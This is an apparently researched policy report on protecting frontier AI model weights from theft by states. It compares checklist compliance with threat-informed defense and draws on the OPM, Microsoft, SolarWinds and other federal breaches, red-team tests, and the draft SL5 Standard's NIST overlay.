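Other weaknesses would have been harder for an assessor to find. CISA notes that audits rarely test the connections between organizations, because of divided ownership and legal agreements. The assessed agency's detection rules looked for hacking tools its staff already knew, and the team got around them by using more than seven programs. CISA added the web server's flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws only after the team had used it, so an agency that relied on the catalogue alone would have patched the flaw too late.

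A bug in one of the team's programs once produced eight gigabytes of traffic in an afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it. A thief who moved that much every day for five months could copy 1.2 terabytes, more than the whole model in the example. Theft is easier to hide on an office network than on a training cluster, where traffic is more regular. Still, a lab that relies on noticing slow theft should test whether its staff would notice it.

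### Where the two approaches meet

In practice the two approaches overlap a good deal. RAND defines its security levels by the attackers each should withstand, but its advice on reaching them consists of lists of measures, some taken from federal rules. NIST lets agencies adjust their controls to the threats they face, and its high baseline requires penetration tests. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Three Dimensions of Threat-Informed Defense* includes "foundational security" as a component of its method.

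General frameworks, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, have moved toward letting each organization set its own requirements. RAND chose predefined lists instead because it found that organizations can then reach very different conclusions about what would stop the same attacker, which matters when a failure would harm other people. It also recognized the risk that a predefined list draws attention away from an organization's particular needs.

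The two approaches differ when an attack succeeds against a system that met its requirements. Suppose a red team copies cluster A's checkpoint a week after the cluster passes its assessment. Under the compliance approach, the theft is documented as a new weakness, and the official may accept the risk while the lab works on a repair. Under the threat-informed approach, the system has failed even though it passed its assessment. A lab that works through RAND's SL4 measures without asking whether its own checkpoints are exposed is therefore still practicing compliance, although it is using a better list of requirements.

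### The case for a fixed list

Compliance checklists are good at catching mundane mistakes. RAND's main aim at SL2 is for an organization to have no gaps in fundamentals such as password rules, email security and multi-factor login. A security team that focuses on exotic attacks can easily overlook an old password file, and CISA's red team showed how far an intruder can get with one.

Outsiders can also check whether a lab meets a list of requirements. This matters to customers, insurers and courts, which need an answer that does not depend on which expert they ask. Two assessors who examine the same system should agree on whether the lab requires two people to approve access to the weights, but they may disagree widely on whether a foreign intelligence service could get in, as RAND's experts did.

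A list of controls can also give organizations a reason to spend money on security when they would rather not. *NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) describes a 2018 Ohio law that protects businesses from lawsuits over data breaches if they have adopted suitable controls, such as those in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The electric grid's regulator uses fines instead, and fined Duke Energy $10 million for 127 violations between 2015 and 2018. But according to the grid expert whom Stevens and colleagues consulted, the regulator punished companies even for weaknesses they reported themselves, which gave them a reason not to look for any.

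Finally, a lab can follow a compliance checklist without classified intelligence, but a threat-informed defense against a state works best with knowledge of what that state is doing now, and much of that is classified. Gekker and colleagues call for the government to share classified threat intelligence with labs, and they treat the mechanism for doing so as not yet built.

### What a state can learn from a public list

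Attackers can read public security standards and look for what they leave out. The grid standards impose fewer controls on smaller power producers, and the grid expert thought attackers could use public information to find those facilities and exploit the gaps. Likewise, if none of the common standards sufficiently covers checkpoints, as the Foundation for American Innovation found, a state can guess where to look in any lab that does only what the standards require. Labs that follow the same standards will also tend to have the same gaps, so a method that works at one may work at others. A state with the budget SL5 assumes could even build its own compliant cluster and practice on it.

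Some controls work just as well after they are published. A thief who knows about cluster B's limit on outbound traffic still has to wait 93 days for the weights. Secrecy matters more for detection. CISA's team read the agency's monitoring rules on a computer it had taken over, then put its programs in folders the rules ignored.

Slow revision of the standards makes the exposure worse. When Stevens and colleagues reported their findings, the grid expert promised to raise them in future working groups, but the next update was years away. The researchers tried to reach the IRS nine times in three months and received only automated replies. The organizations that keep public records of software flaws said flaws in a standard were outside their scope. An intelligence service that found a gap in a standard could therefore exploit it for years, even if someone else had noticed it.

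### Unknown methods and tests that prove little

The threat-informed approach depends on what defenders know about attackers. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense bases its priorities on "what has happened rather than what could happen", and ATT&CK relies on public reports. The Center also acknowledges that attackers keep using familiar methods as long as those methods work, and hold new ones back until defenses improve.

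There is little public evidence of states stealing model weights, so a lab that ranked threats strictly by how often they had occurred would put weight theft near the bottom. But RAND's experts said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND therefore assumes that unknown methods exist and recommends several independent layers of defense: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If a state had an even chance of beating any one layer with a method nobody had seen, it would get through two layers 25 percent of the time, four layers 6 percent and eight layers 0.4 percent. This calculation holds only if the layers are independent, which is hard to achieve when they run on the same operating system or trust the same administrators.

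Defenders can also permit only approved programs and connections, which blocks unfamiliar attacks as well as familiar ones. CISA recommended this to the agency it had tested. In *Getting Started with Threat-Informed Defense*, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense is more skeptical about using such rules to detect intruders, because activity on most networks varies so much that attackers can hide in it. Training clusters may be an exception because their traffic is regular, but research clusters are more like the networks the center describes.

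Red teams have the opposite problem. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less. Suppose each attempt by a capable attacker has a 20 percent chance of success. Three independent attempts would all fail about half the time, and the lab might conclude that it was safe. To be 95 percent confident that the chance was below 10 percent, the lab would need 29 failures in a row. At the Institute for Progress's proposed rate of one attack per quarter, that would take more than seven years, during which the cluster and the attackers would change. No red team has the 1,000 people and several years that RAND assumes for its SL5 attacker.

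A lab can also choose a weak red team, deliberately or not, and then report that it passed. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts who ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness among AI security priorities, though one of the companies behind the paper sells such red-teaming. Without these specifications, an outsider told that a lab passed needs to ask who the attackers were, how long they had and what access they started with.

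## What the OPM breach shows and does not show

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, had broken federal security rules for years before hackers who probably worked for China stole its most sensitive records in 2014 and 2015. OPM's own auditors had published the details of the violations. Critics of compliance-based security still often cite OPM as an organization that followed the rules and lost its files to a foreign state anyway.

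### How the thefts unfolded

OPM ran background investigations for most federal agencies, so it held applicants' security clearance questionnaires, which cover drug use, mental health treatment, debts and foreign contacts. James Comey, then director of the FBI, said his form listed every place he had lived since he was 18 and all his family, according to IAPP's *21.5 million breached in second OPM hack*.

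Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee investigated for a year and published a 241-page report, *The OPM Data Breach* (2016). They dated the first known intrusion to July 2012, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). The Register (2016) reported that US-CERT, the Homeland Security team that helps agencies respond to attacks, warned OPM in 2012 about malware on its servers. OPM started logging traffic in and out of its background investigation system only in March 2014, so probably nobody will ever know what the intruders touched before then.

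Krebs on Security (2016) gives the staff's timeline for what followed. On March 20, 2014, US-CERT told OPM that data was leaving its network. The stolen material included manuals that amounted to a map of OPM's systems. OPM and US-CERT decided to watch the intruder to gather intelligence. On May 7, while they watched, a second intruder logged in with the account of a contractor, KeyPoint, and installed a backdoor. OPM expelled the first intruder on May 27 and believed its network was clean. It found the first trace of the second intruder on April 15, 2015, by which time the thieves had taken three sets of records.

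| Records | People affected | When the thieves took them |
|---|---|---|
| Background investigations | 21.5 million | July and August 2014 |
| Personnel files | 4.2 million | December 2014 |
| Fingerprints | 5.6 million | From March 26, 2015 |

The 5.6 million are among the 21.5 million, according to the *Cyber Aware Case Study* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. OPM announced the loss of the personnel files on June 4, 2015, and the size of the larger theft on July 9. The records also exposed CIA officers who were not in them. The CIA did its own background checks, so a foreign service could look for embassy staff with no OPM file and guess that they were spies. Krebs on Security, citing The Washington Post, notes that the CIA withdrew officers from Beijing as a result.

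The public evidence suggests that China was behind the breach but does not prove it. Federal News Network reported that the Republican staff concluded that the group Axiom was "likely" behind the breach discovered in March 2014 and that Deep Panda was "likely" behind the later ones. They based this on malware and methods that resembled those in earlier attacks. Security companies have tied both groups to China. The committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, said that the report did not name a country, and the Obama administration had not publicly named one when it disclosed the 21.5 million figure. In 2017 the FBI arrested Yu Pingan, a Chinese citizen, for allegedly distributing malware used in the breach, according to The Hacker News' *OPM Hack*. The arrest is weak evidence of who ordered the breach, because someone can supply malware without running the operation.

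### Which systems had a valid authorization

Each year OPM's inspector general, an independent watchdog inside the agency, audits its security under FISMA. In *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (2014), the office found that 11 of the 21 systems due for a new authorization that fiscal year had not received one. OPM had 47 major systems, so nearly a quarter were running without a valid authorization.

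Some of the 11 systems were very important. Esser (2015), in *Statement of Michael R. Esser*, told Congress that two of them were shared platforms that hosted over 65 percent of the systems OPM ran itself. Two others belonged to the office responsible for background investigations. But another, which the inspector general's office co-owned, tracked audit recommendations and held no personal data.

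The audit lists the offices that owned the 11 systems but does not name the systems, so connecting them to the thefts requires some inference. The background investigation files probably sat on at least one system whose authorization had lapsed, because the office that handled them owned two such systems and OPM's main network was probably one of the shared platforms. According to FCW's *OPM's IT authorization process a 'material weakness,' IG says* (2017), that network got a one-year provisional authorization only in September 2016. But the authorizations came due at different points in the year ending September 2014, so one that lapsed that year may still have been valid when the thieves copied the files in July and August.

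The thieves took the 4.2 million personnel files from a data center that the Interior Department ran. Interior's chief information officer, Sylvia Burns, described the intrusion and the repairs in her opening testimony, printed in the House Oversight Committee's *OPM* (2016), but did not mention an authorization. The list of 11 covers OPM's systems, so it does not show whether Interior's data center was authorized. The theft is therefore poor evidence about whether authorization works.

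KeyPoint's chief executive, Eric Hess, testified in the House Oversight Committee's *OPM Data Breach* (2015) that the company had "continuously maintained" its authority to operate from OPM and the Department of Homeland Security.

The intruders' first known entry, in July 2012, also weakens the case for blaming the breach on lapsed authorizations. The inspector general had criticized OPM's authorizations in 2010, but saw improvement and no longer listed them as a concern in the 2012 audit. OPM's paperwork was therefore in better order when the intruders first got in than when they took the files.

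### The claim that compliance failed to stop a state

This claim assumes that OPM met federal requirements and that a state stole its data anyway. The evidence supports the second assumption fairly well, but the first is false. The White House had required card-based login for all federal systems by the start of fiscal year 2012, and three years later none of OPM's 47 major applications required it. OPM had no complete inventory of its servers and databases. Some of its vulnerability scans did not work, some servers went unscanned, and many servers were missing patches. Auditors had rated OPM's management of security a material weakness, the most serious grade, in every audit from 2007 to 2013.

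KeyPoint is a better example for critics of compliance. In August 2014 a Homeland Security team did a penetration test of the company's network, including from the inside. It found problems, which KeyPoint fixed while the team was there, but no malware. In September a different team, which specializes in hunting for intruders, found two KeyPoint computers infected with malware that commercial antivirus programs could not detect. KeyPoint had an intruder despite its authorization and the recent test. Hess said that companies like his had to exceed the FISMA requirements to protect the data. But he also said that investigators had found no sign that sensitive data left KeyPoint, and no link between its intrusion and OPM's. The employee whose login the thieves stole was working on an OPM system.

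After the breach, OPM came closest to compliance without security. In April 2015 its chief information officer, Donna Seymour, extended authorizations that had expired or soon would, according to FedScoop's *Audit*. In June the agency's director, Katherine Archuleta, told Congress that only one of the 11 was still expired. The others had a limited authorization or an extension, which involves no new assessment. In *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit FY 2015*, the inspector general's office counted up to 23 major systems without a valid authorization. OPM then ran an "Authorization Sprint" to catch up, and auditors found significant problems in how it had tested its main network. OPM's new chief information officer replied that the auditors had not seen all the documents.

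The breach gives an AI lab no reason to skip the federal controls, because OPM never applied them properly. Showing that the controls would fail against a state attacker would require cases where thieves succeeded even though the system had a valid authorization.

### The claim that non-compliance let a state in

The claim that following the rules would have prevented the theft needs three premises: OPM lacked protections that the rules required, those protections would have stopped the theft, and the attackers would not have found another way. The audits establish the first premise.

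Two-factor login is the best evidence for the second. Nextgov reports the staff's finding that 99 percent of users needed only a password to get into OPM's networks in 2014. Esser testified that by the end of September that year, more than 95 percent of workstations required a card. The figures may count different things, or OPM may have moved quickly over the summer. The second intruder got in with a stolen login in May 2014. Ann Barron-DiCamillo, who directed US-CERT, testified that OPM's move to two-factor login had cut off the intruder's continued access.

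The committee's summary calls the breach "preventable", but the report itself says more cautiously that basic controls and faster use of security tools could have "significantly delayed, potentially prevented, or significantly mitigated" the theft. The caution is justified. OPM adopted two-factor login for remote users in early 2015, and the thieves began taking fingerprints on March 26. If the change came before that date, it did not stop an intruder who already had a backdoor. Archuleta said that encryption would not have helped, because the intruders had stolen accounts that could decrypt the data.

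There is little evidence for the third premise. *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016), from the committee's Democrats, describes a well-planned campaign against both OPM and its contractors. An attacker who spends years on several targets would probably have tried something else. Barron-DiCamillo also testified that OPM's networks were much like those of similar agencies, so its security failures may have been ordinary, though the files it held were unusually valuable.

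The Democrats refused to endorse the majority's report. They thought it blamed Seymour unfairly and neglected contractors, whose security requirements they considered inadequate. They pointed out that no one in the intelligence agencies had noticed the intruders, and that OPM caught them with tools Seymour had deployed. US-CERT then used OPM's discovery to write detection rules for other agencies, and those rules exposed the theft at Interior.

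The intruders' methods matter more to a lab than the dispute over blame. A lab should require two-factor login on every route to its weights, including contractors' accounts, and should know where every copy of the weights is. It also needs logs from before an intrusion, because without them OPM could not reconstruct what it had lost. If a lab finds one intruder, it should assume there may be another.

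The breach also gives a realistic figure for how long a lab might fail to notice a thief. The second intruder had access for 343 days before OPM found any sign of it. In that time, an intruder limited to one megabit per second could copy a one-terabyte model more than three times.

Labs that adopt clearance-style vetting would also create a smaller collection of the kind of records stolen from OPM. A foreign service that stole the answers to the SL5 Task Force's proposed questionnaire would know which weight custodians had debts or relatives abroad. Chaffetz asked why OPM had kept old investigation files on its network when nobody was using them. A lab could avoid that mistake by moving the answers offline once it has made its vetting decision.

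### Auditors who could only recommend

The breach also shows that the federal system found OPM's faults but could not make the agency fix them. Esser told Congress that owners of systems without a valid authorization faced no consequences. His office had recommended that OPM consider shutting those systems down, but OPM shut down none. Archuleta explained that a shutdown would have stopped payments to retirees and held up new security clearances.

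This lesson assumes that the auditors found the faults in time, that people with the power to act did not, and that acting would have limited the theft. The auditors had been reporting weak management since 2007, years before the first known intrusion. But their shutdown advice came too late for the most sensitive files, because the thieves had copied the background investigations by the end of August 2014 and the auditors sent OPM their draft on September 18. A shutdown that autumn might have saved the fingerprints. To protect the rest, OPM would have had to act on earlier warnings, such as those about two-factor login.

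Some officials had the power to act. Inspectors general can only recommend, but Archuleta could have ordered a shutdown, and the White House budget office was responsible for overseeing agencies' security. The officials who could act would also have had to deal with the disruption. Seymour's own office owned five of the 11 systems. When auditors proposed the shutdown, the office replied that it would avoid any interruption to OPM's work, and it disputed that the lapses amounted to a material weakness. OPM also had few resources to spare for repairs, since it spent only a small fraction of what other agencies did on cybersecurity, according to The Intercept's *OPM Spent Less Than Nearly All Other Federal Agencies on Cybersecurity* (2016).

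The warnings had some effect. OPM had begun moving security work from untrained program staff to specialists, and by 2014 it had a security center that operated around the clock. Auditors lowered their rating of the management problem from a material weakness to a significant deficiency. But these improvements came too slowly to stop the intruders.

A lab that hires outside assessors could easily repeat this pattern. Shutting down systems would idle a lab's training cluster, much as it could have left OPM's retirees unpaid, so executives will be tempted to accept an open finding and carry on. A lab can prepare by agreeing in advance on steps less drastic than a shutdown. For example, if a contractor's account still lacks two-factor login after 30 days, the system could disable the account automatically. The training run would continue, and nobody would have to persuade the person running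 it. Esser's office similarly recommended judging system owners partly on whether their systems had valid authorizations. A lab could evaluate managers partly on the security of the checkpoints they own.

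## Breaches of systems that held a valid authorization

Judging whether federal controls would stop a foreign intelligence service requires cases in which attackers breached a system that held a valid authorization. The OPM breach is a poor test because many of the agency's authorizations had lapsed. Better cases are hard to confirm because official investigators describe how attackers got in but rarely record whether the system's authorization was current. Of the incidents in the table, only the Microsoft one clearly involved an authorized service. Federal rules also required authorizations for the other systems, so most of them probably had one.

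| System | Authorization | Way in | Time undetected | What found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's cloud email, 2023 | FedRAMP | Forged login tokens signed with a stolen key | At least a month | An alert that State Department staff had written |
| Federal networks running SolarWinds Orion, 2020 | Required, status not published | Backdoor in a genuine software update | About nine months | A security company investigating a break-in at its own offices |
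| An unnamed civilian agency, 2024 | Required, status not published | Public server without the latest patch | Three weeks | The agency's monitoring software |
| FBI surveillance records, 2026 | Required, status not published | A third party's access | Not published | The FBI noticed abnormal activity |
| An unnamed civilian agency, 2023 (CISA's test) | Required, status not published | Unpatched web server and a phishing email | Five months | Nobody, until CISA revealed the test |

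### The theft of officials' email from Microsoft

In May 2023 a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government began reading the email of American officials who dealt with China. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that investigated major attacks for the Department of Homeland Security. The Board found that the group had accessed mailboxes at 22 organizations, including those of the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

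When someone logs in to a cloud service, the provider issues a token, a small file that identifies the user, and signs it with a secret key. The mail server checks the signature and opens the mailbox without asking for a password again. Anyone with the key can therefore sign a token for any user. The hackers had a key that Microsoft created in 2016, and Microsoft could not tell the Board how or when they got it.

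Microsoft had meant to retire that key in March 2021 but put it off. It had replaced its consumer keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process led to a major outage. No alarm alerted staff that old keys were still active. The key should have opened only consumer accounts, but a flaw in the software that checks tokens let it open business and government mailboxes as well. Microsoft's servers also accepted tokens that Microsoft had never issued. Google, by contrast, records most of its tokens in a database when it issues them, so a forged token has no matching record.

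Microsoft's Office 365 service had held a FedRAMP authorization for years. NIST's catalogue includes a control on managing cryptographic keys, SC-12, but lets each organization define its own requirements for storing and destroying them. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that federal rules "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance". It asked NIST to update the catalogue and FedRAMP to re-examine older authorizations and hold special reviews of authorized services in high-impact cases. NIST had added a control on protecting such keys, IA-13, in November 2023, but left it out of all three baselines.

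A stricter key control might still have missed this key, which belonged to Microsoft's consumer identity system. The authorization for the government service may not have covered that system, and an assessor working inside the boundary would have had little reason to look there. A lab faces the same risk if it runs separate login systems for customers and researchers. It should test whether a credential from the customer system gives access to any research systems.

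The State Department caught the intruders because its security team had written its own alert, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, which watched a log of who opened which emails. The alert had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have been mistaken for normal use, but the team investigated anyway. Microsoft sold that log only with a premium license, which the Commerce Department did not have, so Commerce could not search its own records for earlier activity. The Board wants cloud companies to give every customer such logs at no extra charge.

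Microsoft initially said that the hackers had probably found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. By this account, engineers had moved the file from an isolated network to a less protected one for debugging. Microsoft later admitted that it had found no crash dump containing the key, though it confirmed that its procedures had once allowed such files to leave the isolated network. Labs should still take the possibility seriously, because a crash dump from a training job can contain pieces of the model.

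### SolarWinds

The Russian Foreign Intelligence Service broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company, and hid a backdoor in updates to the company's network management software, Orion. SolarWinds began sending out the altered updates in March 2020. Federal agencies used Orion widely, according to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). The Russians gained access to the networks of nine agencies, according to the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022). The security company FireEye found the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating how hackers had entered its own network.

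Several federal controls worked as intended but did not help against the SolarWinds backdoor. NIST's catalogue includes a control for confirming that software comes from its real vendor, usually by checking a digital signature. SolarWinds had signed the altered updates, so they passed. Agencies that installed updates promptly got the backdoor sooner. A short waiting period before installing would have protected a team from the malicious PyTorch package, but not from a backdoor that went undetected for nine months.

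An existing control could have contained the attack, because the backdoor had to contact its operators over the internet. In June 2021 CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, told Senator Ron Wyden that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections from the Orion servers would have neutralized it. On some networks with that setup, CISA had seen the backdoor try to connect, fail, and do no further harm. NIST's moderate and high baselines require agencies to deny network traffic they have not approved. Wales cautioned that blocking all outgoing traffic was not practical for every agency. No public record shows what the nine agencies' assessors had accepted. A training cluster needs far fewer outside connections than an office, so a lab has less reason to allow exceptions.

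Outsiders found both the Microsoft and the SolarWinds intrusions, so a lab needs a way for outsiders to report what they notice. According to ASIS International, an association for security professionals, CISA was slower to respond to a data breach it suffered in 2026 because it had no channel for reports about its own weaknesses.

### Later intrusions at an agency and the FBI

In September 2025 CISA published lessons from an attack on an unnamed civilian agency. The attackers entered on July 11, 2024 through a flaw in GeoServer, a program that publishes maps and geographic data. The flaw had become public 11 days earlier. The agency's monitoring software flagged one of the attackers' tools on July 15, but nobody saw the alert, and the agency took about three weeks to notice the intrusion. Anvilogic, a security company, adds that one of the agency's public web servers had no such software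 and that the agency was slow to bring in outside help. The agency had never rehearsed its response plan.

CISA lists slow patching among the agency's failures, but the agency was probably following the rules. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws on July 15, four days after the break-in, and gave agencies until August 5 to fix it. FedRAMP's traditional 30-day limit for high-risk flaws would not have expired either. The deadline was so generous that an assessor could have marked the patching control as met on the day the attackers got in. The unread alert is a different kind of failure, because the control catalogue requires agencies to review what their monitoring tools report, and this agency had bought the tool but did not reliably do the review.

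On February 17, 2026, the FBI began investigating abnormal activity in a system that records which numbers a monitored phone calls and which numbers call it. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) cites two people familiar with the case, who described a Justice Department notice to Congress. CPO Magazine reports that the FBI declared a "major incident", the formal FISMA term for a serious breach, and said the intruder got in through a third party. The FBI has not said which control failed.

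The FBI kept records of monitored numbers on an unclassified network, although a foreign service could use them to learn which of its agents the FBI had discovered. If an agency underestimates the harm a breach would do, a system can meet every control the agency chose and still be underprotected.

### Tests by friendly attackers

The agency that CISA's red team entered in 2023 also had poorly separated networks and inadequate log collection, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Red Team Exercise Finds Critical Vulnerabilities in Federal Civilian Agency*. NIST's catalogue includes controls for both network separation and log collection.

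In January 2023 the Interior Department's inspector general reported cracking 21 percent of the department's active passwords. The most common one, Password-1234, protected 478 accounts. The department's rules on length and types of characters were too weak to exclude it, so an automated audit would have passed all 478 accounts.

A year later, the same office imitated a data thief. In more than 100 tests over a week, the office copied over a gigabyte of fake personal records out of one of the department's cloud systems. The department did not notice or stop any of the attempts. It had also never run the regular tests of the system's data protections that its own rules required. A lab can run this test cheaply by creating a checkpoint-sized file of random numbers and trying to copy it out of the cluster by every route.

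### What breaches can and cannot prove

A single breach of an authorized system shows that authorization does not guarantee security. Stiles (2018) makes this point about the federal and payment card frameworks, among others, in *Information Security Trust and Outcomes*. It is more useful to know how much authorization lowers the chance of a breach, but a list of breaches cannot show that.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 systems have an authorization, and in a year attackers breach 2 percent of those and 5 percent of the other 100. They would breach 18 authorized systems and five unauthorized ones. Nearly four out of five breached systems would have had an authorization, even though systems without one were two and a half times as likely to be breached.

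Nobody seems to have published an actual comparison of breach rates for systems with and without a current authorization. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) already collects most of the information needed. OMB's *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2024) drew on reports from agencies, inspectors general and the Department of Homeland Security. The comparison would need careful interpretation, because agencies may take more trouble over the systems that attackers want most.

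The public record is also skewed toward failures. Attacks that a firewall stops rarely make the news, so Wales's remark about networks that blocked the SolarWinds backdoor is valuable. Intrusions that nobody notices also leave no public record. Early official statements can be wrong. In August 2025 Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem said that hackers had taken no sensitive data from her department. *Hacker stole sensitive FEMA and border patrol data in months-long breach* (Lyngaas and Cohen, 2025) reports that twelve days later officials confirmed the theft of employee data from FEMA, the disaster relief agency, and from the border agency. Investigations as thorough as the Cyber Safety Review Board's into Microsoft may become rarer, because the department dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

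Public information about breaches is scarcest for classified networks, although the plans for SL5 borrow most heavily from their rules. In 2026 intruders got into a system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to analyze public information. Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked* reports that officials were confident that no classified information was involved. Associated Press' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026) reports a similar assurance about an Air Force platform, but it comes from one anonymous person. The shortage of known breaches on classified networks may mean that the stricter rules work, but it is weak evidence because the government would probably keep such a breach secret.

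### Audit scores and the number of incidents

*Security Breaches in the U.S. Federal Government* (Pang and Tanriverdi, 2017) is the closest thing to a test of compliance in the federal government. Inspectors general had scored agencies from 0 to 100 on ten areas of security management, such as access control and staff training. The paper relates the scores of 23 large agencies from fiscal years 2012 to 2015 to the incidents each agency reported. It compares each agency with itself in other years, so that lasting differences between agencies, such as the nature of their work, don't distort the result, and it adjusts for budget, staff numbers and security spending.

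Higher scores were associated with fewer cases of unauthorized access and malware, but only weakly with the total number of incidents. Agencies reported slightly more policy violations, such as sending personal data without encryption, when their scores were higher.

The size of the effect is uncertain, and in the model it depends on the share of its IT budget that an agency spends on new systems. For an agency that spends nothing on them, ten extra points went with about 27 percent fewer cases of unauthorized access. At the average share, 23 percent, the published coefficients imply about 9 percent fewer. But Pang and Tanriverdi rounded those coefficients so heavily that the unrounded figure could be anywhere from 19 percent fewer to 2 percent more.

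The incident counts are a poor measure of the threat to a lab. Mishandled paper records and lost or stolen equipment make up about half of the average agency's total. Agencies with better monitoring may also report more incidents because they notice more, which would hide some of the benefit of a high score. The counts also depend on reporting rules. The government's total fell from 77,183 to 30,899 between 2015 and 2016, after the budget office stopped requiring agencies to report incidents that did not affect their work.

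Agencies and inspectors general told GAO that some of the measures used in the audits do not accurately evaluate security programs. In a separate report, GAO found that the overall rating, which is either "effective" or "not effective", does not distinguish between agencies that differ considerably.

SecurityScorecard (2024), a company that sells security ratings, matched 16,583 breaches between 2019 and 2023 with the same number of cases without a breach. The company used machine learning to make its scores track the likelihood of a breach, so a close link between scores and breaches is partly a result of the method. Its ratings are not audits, and they do not show whether meeting NIST's controls helps prevent breaches.

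Pang and Tanriverdi found a clearer link between incidents and the age of an agency's systems. Each percentage point of the IT budget shifted from maintaining old systems to building new ones was associated with about 5 percent fewer incidents. AI clusters are new, so labs start with this advantage, though intruders can still get in through old systems elsewhere in the company.

### Better lists, faster checks and neither

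| Failure | State of the control | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft kept an old signing key active | In the list, but the company set its own terms | A better list, then automatic checks |
| Microsoft charged extra for access logs | Missing | A better list |
| Interior allowed Password-1234 | Met on paper | A better list |
| An agency had not yet patched GeoServer | Probably met, with a deadline that was too long | A shorter deadline |
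| Agencies did not read their alerts | In the list, but not working | Faster checking |
| Interior never tested its data protections | In the list, but ignored | Faster checking |
| SolarWinds signed an update with a backdoor in it | Met | Neither |

Faster checks help only if they cover the right requirement. Software that compared Microsoft's keys with an age limit every day would have flagged the 2016 key, but only if someone had first set the limit. Someone also has to act on the result. SC Media's *FBI contractor removed after data breach due to unapplied security patch* reports that the FBI lost data on thousands of employees in 2026 because a contractor had not installed a critical patch. A daily scan could have found the missing patch, but the FBI would have needed to be able to scan the contractor's machines and make the contractor fix them.

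Neither remedy would have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, since the update was genuine and nobody outside Russian intelligence knew what it contained. A list also cannot address the theft of Microsoft's key until someone finds out how it happened. Against attacks like these, a lab has to rely on limiting what an intruder can do after getting in, for example by blocking outgoing connections, which stopped the backdoor on some networks, or by capping outbound traffic in hardware.

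## Government control lists rewritten for AI

Attackers breached some authorized systems that had no rule against the weakness they used, and others whose owners had set the terms of the relevant rule too loosely. NIST addresses both problems with overlays, which are published sets of additions and changes that fit its control catalogue to one kind of system. Two groups are writing overlays for AI. The SL5 Task Force wants to stop foreign intelligence services from copying frontier model weights, while NIST is writing for any organization that builds or uses AI.

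### How an overlay changes a control

NIST leaves blanks in many controls for organizations to fill in. Control SI-7(15), for example, requires a cryptographic check on software and firmware before anyone installs it, and each organization decides which software and firmware to include. An agency could write "operating system updates" in the blank and meet the control. NIST allows overlay writers to pick controls from the catalogue, modify them, fill in the blanks and add guidance for the people who carry them out.

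The entry for SI-7(15) in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has four parts.

| Part | Writer | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Control | NIST | Authenticate [blank] cryptographically before installation |
| Discussion | NIST | Check for a digital signature that the organization recognizes, and consider how to manage the keys |
| Value | SL5 Task Force | "All code executing on AI accelerators within Weight Enclaves, including operator binaries" |
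| Guidance | SL5 Task Force | The accelerator verifies each signature before it runs the code. The lab makes sure that nobody can combine approved programs to leak data, and keeps logs that reveal tampering |

An operator binary is a small compiled program for one mathematical step, such as multiplying two matrices. AI software often generates these programs while a job is running, so nobody installs them in the usual sense. The task force's guidance therefore moves the check from installation to when the chip runs the code.

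The overlay also changes what an assessor would look for. With NIST's text alone, the assessor could inspect the signatures on last month's updates, whereas with the overlay they could send an accelerator an unsigned program and confirm that the chip will not run it.

A companion control, CM-7(5), bans all software that is not on an approved list. The task force uses it for the rule that only tested and signed code may run in a weight enclave. NIST's text leaves blank how often the list must be reviewed, and the task force does not fill it in. Labs choose any value that the draft leaves open, so one lab could review its list every week and another every three years.

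### The SL5 Standard as a document

The SL5 Task Force is a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit. Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, and Lisa Thiergart lead it. In May 2025 Thiergart described a group of around 40 people. When the draft came out in March 2026, the technical side alone had about 100, including engineers from the labs, government security specialists and data center companies. Reiner and Thiergart wrote the draft with four colleagues. They thank contributors including Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), but note that being named does not imply agreement with the whole document.

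The draft is version 0.1 and is marked preliminary on its title page. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives June 4, 2026 as the date of the latest update and still lists the draft as version 0.1, and no newer version seems to exist. Nobody seems to have published a detailed critique, so the best guide to the draft's weaknesses is the task force's own list of open questions.

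The task force gives three reasons for building on NIST's catalogue: high-security organizations already rely on it, they could easily adopt an overlay, and an overlay shows exactly what is new compared with existing rules.

Later versions will map SL5 to Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's level for Secret information. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an unfinished online prototype, describes Impact Level 6 as four layers, starting with FedRAMP High and then adding the rules for national security systems, an overlay for classified information and the department's own additions to FedRAMP. When two layers conflict, the later one applies. SL5 would start from these layers, with some controls selected differently and new ones added.

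Until the task force finishes that mapping, the draft shows what the task force adds to each of the 43 controls but not the full list a lab would have to meet. The task force says most controls in existing high-security baselines are also necessary, so a lab that met only those 43 would still be well short of SL5.

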